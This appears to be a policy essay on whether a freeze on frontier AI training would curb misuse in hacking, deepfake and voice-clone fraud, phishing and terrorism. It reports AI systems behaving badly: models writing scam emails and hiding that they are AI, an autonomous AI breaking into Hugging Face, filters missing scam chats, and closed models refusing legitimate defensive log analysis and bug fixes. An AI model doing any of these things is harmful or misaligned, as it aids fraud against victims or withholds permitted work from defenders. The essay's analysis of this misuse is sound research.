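Sub-frontier models are already useful for much of the routine work of hacking. Attackers used DeepSeek to search for vulnerable systems, choose and adapt published exploits, and write scripts. People with some skill then used the results to break into organisations, mostly poorly protected ones. All of this would still be possible under a training cap, and attackers would keep finding new targets because organisations are slow to patch.

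Closed models still seem to have the advantage in long attacks with little human help. One example is the 2025 Claude campaign. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes another, a ransomware attack in which AI agents got through several layers of a company's defences, which would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker said during negotiations that the agents ran on frontier models. None of the detailed DeepSeek cases shows a model completing an attack like this by itself.

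But a model at the frontier in 2025 may no longer be there. The Claude campaign began before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched in AISI's simulated attack. Some open-weight models may therefore already be capable of a similar campaign, even if DeepSeek's are not. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3, a more powerful open-weight model, and believes it costs too much for hackers to run. Cheaper chips would lower that cost during a freeze.

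In the detailed DeepSeek cases, attackers relied on known flaws, weak passwords and badly built websites. They also weren't shown finding new flaws in widely used software, but attackers may not need a frontier model for this either, since GLM-5.3 has found a new flaw in Firefox in a test. The best closed models remain much more reliable at completing whole attacks, so a freeze would do most to limit what attackers could gain from later models in that area.

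## Fraud by cloned voice, false video and automated chat

Fraud depends less on frontier models than hacking or biological weapons do, because a fraudster only has to convince a person. One of the best-known cases dates from January 2024, more than two years before GLM-5.2 came out. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was an AI-generated fake, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

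### How the Arup fraud worked

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the firm. The fraud began with a phishing email whose sender posed as the financial officer in Britain and invited the employee to a group call about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the officer, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. The fake officer gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, then the fraudsters sent more by instant message.

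According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but made 15 transfers before checking with the company. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible. The fake video mattered, but so did tactics that fraudsters used long before AI, including a senior person's name, a demand for secrecy and steady pressure over about a week.

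Police have not said which software made the video. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), because nobody had broken into the company's systems. Greig later tried making a live deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing. The fraudsters' task was easier because they could remake a recording until it looked right.

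### Cloning a voice on a laptop

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of someone speaking and reads any text aloud in a similar voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company Zyphra released in November 2026 with its weights and training code. The model has 886 million weights, about 100 million of them active at a time, and can run on a laptop or smartphone. In Zyphra's own tests in four languages, its clones resembled the original speakers about as closely as those of closed systems.

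The main training run used 4.5 trillion tokens, so the formula used earlier gives:

6 × 10⁸ × (4.5 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about a quarter of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. The figure leaves out a separate model that turns sound into tokens, but the draft counts each training run separately. A company could therefore probably train a better voice cloner during a freeze without asking permission. Models already released, like the image generator that Runway withdrew, would also stay in circulation.

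Existing voice clones can fool many listeners. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played pairs of recordings to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes in 59% of responses when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person and 26% for recordings of two different people. The clones came from a commercial system, and listeners usually could not name the speaker. Someone who knows the voice well might do better, though a parent who hears a child in distress may not listen critically.

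People are also poor at recognising artificial voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. In a test using 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants scored below chance, partly because they often took real people for machines. Brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy, according to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Telling people to listen more carefully is therefore unlikely to protect them.

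### Trials of automated phishing

Phishing emails usually try to make the recipient click a link, which may lead to a fake login page or harmful software. Researchers can safely test whether people click by sending links that only record the click. The table compares two such trials, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024).

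| Who wrote the email | Clicked, 2023 trial (%) | Clicked, 2024 trial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 19–28 | 12 |
| Human experts or their rules | 69–79 | 54 |
| AI alone | 30–44 | 54 |
| AI with human help | 43–81 | 56 |

In the 2024 trial, the researchers divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person in the AI groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this information to write them a personal email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The human experts wrote one email offering a research collaboration and used it for their whole group.

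The AI had caught up with the experts, but partly because the experts' click rate was lower than in 2023. Each group had about 25 people, so each 2024 figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that AI emails beat ordinary phishing, but it cannot show that they were exactly as good as the experts'.

The bigger change is in cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that researching and writing one personalized email takes $2 worth of a worker's time, and that one recipient in 2,000 loses $2,000. The average email then brings in $1, so the fraudster loses $1 on each. If a model writes an equally good email for 2 cents, the fraudster makes 98 cents on each and has a reason to send millions. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large groups of targets, though their figure comes from an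 economic model and not from data on what criminals earn.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Meta's models, whose weights the company was then publishing, wrote 91 of the emails and got eight clicks. DeepSeek's models wrote 40 and got no clicks. Grok's emails got three clicks, Claude's got one and GPT's got none.

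These numbers are too small to rank the models, and the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that a person would have lost money. But the trial does show that open-weight models can write emails that get people to click. One successful email offered free coffee at a charity event, and Meta's model wrote it even though the researchers stated in the request that the aim was to scam people.

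### Romance scams with an AI partner

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers chat with the victims.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do that work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was a program running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as support. The program delayed its replies, split long messages and added small typing errors. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

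About ten volunteers installed the AI's app and four installed the human's (46% and 18%). The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages. However, the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and experienced scammers would probably have done better. Neither the AI nor the humans asked for money. The study shows that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it's weaker evidence that models are better at this than criminals.

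Nobody in this trial used an open-weight model, but one would probably have been enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and CAISI has since found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a much later model. This conclusion is an inference, because CAISI's tests don't measure charm or persuasion.

Scammers may not need open weights to avoid safeguards. A single instruction stopped the closed models from disclosing that they were AI. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them, because a friendly chat looks harmless until somebody asks for money. The company providing the model might still notice one customer running hundreds of similar conversations.

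### What the official figures count

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85% of this. Losses in complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million. The table shows the FBI's figures for the five costliest kinds of online fraud. In business email compromise, a fraudster impersonates a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments, as happened at Arup.

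| Type of crime | All losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints mentioning AI ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3 |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0 |
| False technical support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 929 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Impersonating officials | 798 | 7 | 0.9 |
| All internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3 |

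The true share is probably higher than 4.3%, because victims who never suspect that a voice or message is artificial won't mention AI. The FBI makes this point about investment scams. In a programme that warned victims of these scams, 78% of those contacted in 2025 did not know they were being scammed. But a mention of AI does not prove that AI caused the loss. AI may have polished a few messages in a scam that would have worked without it, and some complaints may concern false investments in AI products.

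The figures also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not record mentions of AI in its 2023 and 2024 totals. The overall rise of 26% is weak evidence of one, since it could have many causes.

Hong Kong's figures show no clear trend either. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* reports that losses fell 11.3% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion (just over US$1 billion). Losses in the first quarter of 2026 were 18.6% higher than a year earlier, according to The Standard. But losses from technology crime, which includes most online fraud, fell 17.1% in the first five months of 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). In those months, police recorded no deepfake scams and 1,009 phishing scams, nearly as many phishing scams as in all of 2025.

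That zero may mean that deepfake fraud is rare in Hong Kong, or that victims and police seldom recognise it. The city had recorded three such cases between January and November 2024, according to its government. A single large case can matter more than the number of cases. In one of the three, a syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments, with more than HK$360 million at stake.

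### How fraud could grow during a freeze

A freeze would not stop criminals from adopting tools that already exist, and many have only begun to do so. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds or in related jobs such as money laundering. From late 2024, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said their groups used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. But fewer than 35% described attempts to automate the work, such as having one person use a model to chat with several victims at once.

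The main obstacle to automation was price, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company to run the model. That obstacle would shrink during a freeze as chips got cheaper. Police raids could also push criminals towards automation, because a program does not need a guarded building.

Scam operations have a lot of work to automate. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, made first contact with victims or built up their trust, mostly through scripted messages. If existing models let each of them handle three times as many conversations, they could do the work of nearly 800 people.

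Losses would probably not triple as well. Only a few senior staff at the compounds handle the final step of getting the victim to pay, and the compounds need bank accounts and money launderers to collect the proceeds. Many of the extra conversations would be with people who were less lonely, less wealthy or more cautious. But a group that writes fluently in more languages can look for victims in countries it could not reach before.

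Small technical improvements would continue too. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes how researchers taught a model that generates video with sound to imitate a particular voice by adding one small layer and training the model for a fairly short time. The model then matched speakers' voices more closely than five specialised voice cloners did.

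### Controls on payments and identity

The most useful controls work however convincing the fake is. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions, but this will become less useful as the software improves. The police also recommend checking any request for money with a phone call. If the employee at Arup had called the financial officer on a number already in the company's records, even a perfect imitation on the video call would not have helped the fraudsters.

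Once a victim has paid, speed matters most. The FBI runs a service that asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. That rate covers only cases reported in time, and the amount frozen equals only about 3% of all reported losses. A freeze can also prevent another theft. After the service flagged an account in March 2025, the bank holding it recognised a fraudulent payment of more than $6 million from a city government in Oregon, and the city's bank recalled the money.

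Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud, which gives them more time to check it. These delays inconvenience some honest customers, so they work best for unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new account.

Banks and police can also warn people before they pay. The FBI estimates that its warnings to victims of cryptocurrency scams saved them about $226 million in 2025. In Hong Kong, police and banks look for likely victims and try to persuade them to stop sending money. The Hong Kong government credits this scheme with preventing 7,987 frauds between May 2023 and March 2026, and estimates that it saved people more than HK$780 million. One of the older volunteers who clicked a link in the California trial, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently escaped a real scam because the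 bank declined the payment.

Making banks pay for fraud gives them a stronger reason to intervene. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which means the receiving bank loses money if it lets criminals open accounts. The rule covers individuals, small businesses and charities, so it would not have helped a company the size of Arup. It also does not cover cryptocurrency payments, which are how victims usually pay in the investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025.

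Phone companies can also make impersonation harder. American rules require them to attach a digital signature to many calls so that the receiving network can check the caller's number. This helps against a fraudster who displays a bank's number, but not against one who calls from an ordinary number or uses WhatsApp. Hong Kong's phone companies look for suspicious patterns of calls and had suspended about 1.59 million local numbers by the end of May 2026, though that figure doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented.

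Banks also need better ways to identify new customers, because a face on a screen is now weak proof of identity. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ13*, a criminal group took identity cards that people had reported lost and replaced the portraits with deepfakes. The altered cards passed several banks' online face checks, and the group opened 19 accounts. The city plans to have customers' phones read the chip in the card and compare the data with government records, which a false portrait cannot change. But customers can use this check only if they have signed up for the government's voluntary digital identity service.

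## Claude Mythos Preview and what a halt does for defenders

Payment checks protect people from fraud without AI, but people who defend software increasingly use AI models, so a freeze would affect their tools as well as the attackers'. The largest attempt to give defenders a head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic thought the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in free use. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS uses the term "differential access" for giving selected defenders a capability before everyone else.

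### What Project Glasswing found and how much got fixed

The model soon found flaws that people and automated tests had missed for years. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

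Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software. It sends likely flaws to outside security firms to check, then reports the real ones to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers have also asked for unchecked reports. The table compares the November totals on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) with the May figures, some of which Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in a message to a security mailing list.

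| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fix released | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no fix yet | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual time should be shorter, because maintainers will reject some reports as mistaken.

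The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account. Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual flaws alongside the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

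According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the two totals differ because the dashboard's 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck used only the ledger's own labels. The dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger rose by 15. VulnCheck's figure for recent progress therefore looks much too low. Neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small part of what Anthropic has reported.

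Much of the time goes into checking possible flaws. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) blames a shortage of reviewers. The new service sends unchecked reports to maintainers who opt in, so the checking falls to people who may have even less time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, looked at 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Even before the service began, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

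Companies repairing their own code have done better. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Staff and procedures seem to have mattered more than having the best model.

### How much better the model was

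Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. AISI's tests also showed the clearest improvement on long simulated attacks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

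The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, which people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

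Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage for defenders may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people time. The model's severity ratings still need checking, though. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity.

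If a freeze had begun in March 2026, defenders could probably have spent more on older models and found many of the same flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, though with more false alarms to check. Attackers would have missed the larger improvement, which was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI likewise treats the lag of four to seven months it measured in hacking as preparation time for defenders.

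Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping new models closed for longer. The other is to forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation can start before any model has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats preparation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities.

Defenders had less than five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's release of the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at building exploits in Anthropic's test. They may have had longer before an open-weight model could match it at complete attacks. But when GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software.

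How much time a freeze would add depends on who has the capability when it begins. Take a freeze of five years and a normal lag of seven months:

- If no model has the capability yet but experts can see it coming, defenders get the whole five years, plus whatever lag follows.
- If closed models have had it for two months, defenders would normally have about five months left. An extended cap could turn those months into years. A plain training cap might add little, because it would not stop open-weight developers from catching up.
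- If people can already download a model with the capability, the buffer is over and a freeze adds nothing to it.

Defenders can still reduce the harm in the last case, but attackers will be using the capability while they do. A freeze would help defenders indirectly by giving them fewer new threats to deal with at once. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several kinds of misuse become possible within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

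### Whether defenders would lose their best tools

Opponents of a freeze argue that defenders need models stronger than the attackers'. Toner has heard the argument that a newer model could protect computers against hacking by older models, or help develop vaccines against viruses designed with older models. A freeze would stop defenders from getting those newer models, while attackers kept every open-weight model they had. In July 2026, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the related complaint that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks "that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

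Sacks was objecting to limits on using models, not on training them. A training cap would let defenders keep the models that companies had already built, including closed ones that attackers could not download. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access to models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. During a freeze, companies could extend such access to many more hospitals, water companies and small software projects. Defenders would keep their advantage for as long as the best models stayed closed.

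Defenders would still lose something in a halt, because a future model might check its own findings so reliably, and write such good repairs, that maintainers would need only minutes for each one. That would remove the main obstacle Glasswing ran into, which existing models may never be good enough to do. But the same model would probably be better at attacking too, and its skills would eventually spread.

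### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Defenders also use open-weight models, which a freeze would leave in place. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole access keys and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

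Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and staff then had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Using those servers also kept the stolen keys listed in the log from leaving the company.

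Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode shows that safeguards can stop defenders as well as attackers, so access for verified security staff would be especially important during a freeze, when no better open-weight models would be released.

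The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying the systems that stopped this attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Papadatos has the stronger argument. Hugging Face has AI engineers and powerful servers, and most hospitals have neither. A freeze would only spare hospitals from facing much better models before they had dealt with the present ones. It would not slow down a gang that was finding new uses for an existing model.

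### When the balance improves

Whether defenders gain ground during a freeze can be worked out roughly by counting exposed flaws, meaning flaws in software people are using that attackers could exploit with the models they have. Each month:

change in exposed flaws = new flaws + newly reachable flaws − repairs

New flaws are those that programmers or AI models add when they write code. Newly reachable flaws already existed, but attackers needed a better model to exploit them. Repairs count only once users have installed them.

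The sum does not include the number of flaws defenders have found, because finding a flaw does not remove it. That number does limit how many flaws can be repaired, since nobody can deliberately fix a flaw they don't know about. In the open-source part of Glasswing, far more flaws have been found than repaired, so finding them faster would mostly add to the backlog of repairs.

The figures in the next table are invented. They start from 10,000 exposed flaws.

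| | New flaws a month | Newly reachable a month | Repairs a month | Change a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, slow repair | 100 | 0 | 80 | +20 |
| Freeze, moderate repair | 100 | 0 | 250 | −150 |
| Freeze, more people on repair | 100 | 0 | 600 | −500 |
| No freeze, moderate repair | 100 | 300 | 250 | +150 |
| No freeze, better models speed up repair | 100 | 300 | 800 | −400 |

During a freeze, exposure falls only if defenders fix flaws faster than new ones appear. With moderate repair, they would clear the backlog of 10,000 flaws in about five and a half years. With slow repair, the backlog would grow even though attackers' models never improved.

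The last row represents the opponents' case. Compared with the moderate freeze, better models expose 300 more flaws a month but allow 550 more repairs, and defenders clear the backlog in about two years. So a freeze helps defenders only if it cuts repairs by less than it cuts newly exposed flaws. The third row shows that defenders could also make up for the lost repairs by assigning more people to the work.

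Glasswing's results favour a freeze for software that volunteers maintain, because people have found flaws in it much faster than they have fixed them. The results are less clear for large companies, which can assign staff to the work and have sometimes fixed flaws nearly as fast as they found them. Nobody has measured how many more repairs the next generation of models would make possible, so a freeze could still turn out to be worse for defenders.

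The table's zeros are optimistic, because post-training could make more flaws reachable during a freeze, as it did with GLM-5.3. The sum also treats all flaws alike, although one flaw in a common firewall may matter more than a thousand in programs that few people use. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

Slow installation of fixes also leaves users exposed, because attackers can build exploits from fixes that have been published. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If governments and suppliers used a freeze to cut that to a week, they would protect users even if nobody found another flaw.

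### Why biology and fraud are different

Software is unusually easy to defend in one respect. A maintainer can fix a flaw once and send the same repair to millions of machines. No model can then exploit that flaw on a machine that has installed the repair. People can't fix the body's weaknesses to disease this way. Vaccines come closest, but each usually protects against only one disease or a few, and health services have to make them and give them to people one at a time.

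Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better outbreak detection. Most of these take years to put in place, so a buffer of a few months is nearly useless, but a long freeze could make a large difference. These defences would reduce the harm from an attack whether or not a model had helped with it, and many would also help against natural outbreaks.

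Fraud gives defenders the least to repair, because it exploits people's trust, and a fraudster who fails with one person can try another. Good voice-cloning tools are already public, so a halt would not give defenders time to prepare for them. Banks could still use the models they already have during a halt. At one bank that is a Glasswing partner, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

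## Whether the remaining misuse could be catastrophic

People could keep using existing models for fraud, hacking and planning attacks throughout a freeze. That alone would not refute the case for a freeze, because the remaining misuse might kill far fewer people than the thousands Toner sets as the threshold for catastrophe.

A freeze can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if the remaining danger is serious. It only has to make the world safer than it would be if models kept improving. The claim that a freeze blocks every route to catastrophe requires more. For misuse, it is true only if existing models, with any improvements people could still make to them, add almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophic attack.

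### Whether humanity would survive

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ranks dangers partly by whether people could recover from them. It accepts that misuse might cause unprecedented catastrophes but says humanity would probably survive them, whereas an AI that permanently took power from humans would plausibly lead to extinction.

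Survival is a very low standard, since humanity also survived Covid-19 and both world wars. MIRI's argument is a good reason to worry more about superintelligence than misuse, and so to expect a freeze to lower total risk, but it does not show that misuse during a freeze would be minor.

Someone can share MIRI's ranking and still expect misuse to kill a great many people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible years, most with few or no deaths and a few with millions. But the essay also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and concludes that releasing the models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to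 keep AI under control.

The figure of 100,000 deaths a year comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people according to the essay. By its estimate, the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.3%, or some allowance for deadlier pandemics. The estimate is rough, but even 30,000 deaths a year would be far too many to consider the route blocked.

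In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat terrorism and rivalry between states as separate problems. They expect governments to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. That threat works against a country with large data centres to lose, but a terrorist with a downloaded model offers no comparable target.

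To keep terrorists and small hostile states from misusing AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls like those on nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track advanced chips, and AI companies would protect unpublished weights from theft and block harmful requests they detect. If they are right that this misuse is a separate problem from the race between the great powers, a treaty that stopped the race would still leave the misuse to be solved. Their proposals would help most with closed models and the largest open-weight ones.

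### The weapons terrorists have used

Terrorists kill thousands of people every year, nearly all with guns and explosives. Biological attacks by groups or individuals have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing nobody. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known illness. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory.

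In an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander found that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. The list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. Alexander adds that the usual agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, don't scale. They don't normally spread from person to person, so an attacker has to expose each victim directly.

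The record is good evidence that most biological attacks fail, but we can learn almost nothing about the worst case from the median death toll. In an invented example where 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth starts a pandemic that kills 3 million, the median is zero but the average is 30,000 deaths per attack. A short list of past attacks could easily contain no example of the rare event that matters most.

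Terrorists also tend to choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with mechanical timers made to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical and biological weapons but has never shown a serious ability to use them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will take up AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

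The known cases fit this pattern. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, reports that members of Islamic State have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to carry them. Police called the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026, and reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that they said the group had been using AI for years.

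In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Companies could still improve the safeguards on these hosted models during a freeze.

Better planning could make conventional attacks much deadlier. Breaking Defense compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which it says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. It also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. It attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could help with.

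Even the deadlier attack in each pair killed fewer than 200 people. Conventional attacks can kill more. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000, but very few groups have managed anything on that scale. If existing models did help someone kill far more people than that, it would most likely be through a contagious pathogen or an attack on systems people need to survive, such as power and water.

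Whether the past is a good guide depends on why terrorists have avoided biological weapons. If they prefer bombs and guns because these weapons serve their aims, better advice about viruses will change little. If they avoided viruses mainly because making them was too difficult, a model that makes the work easier could change their choice. Al-Qaeda and Aum both wanted biological weapons but failed to make effective ones, so difficulty is at least part of the explanation.

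The record of terrorism also leaves out governments, which have laboratories and staff that terrorists usually lack. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, but four months later the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking. A hostile government could run a model of that size without anyone's permission.

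### Whether small attacks would come first

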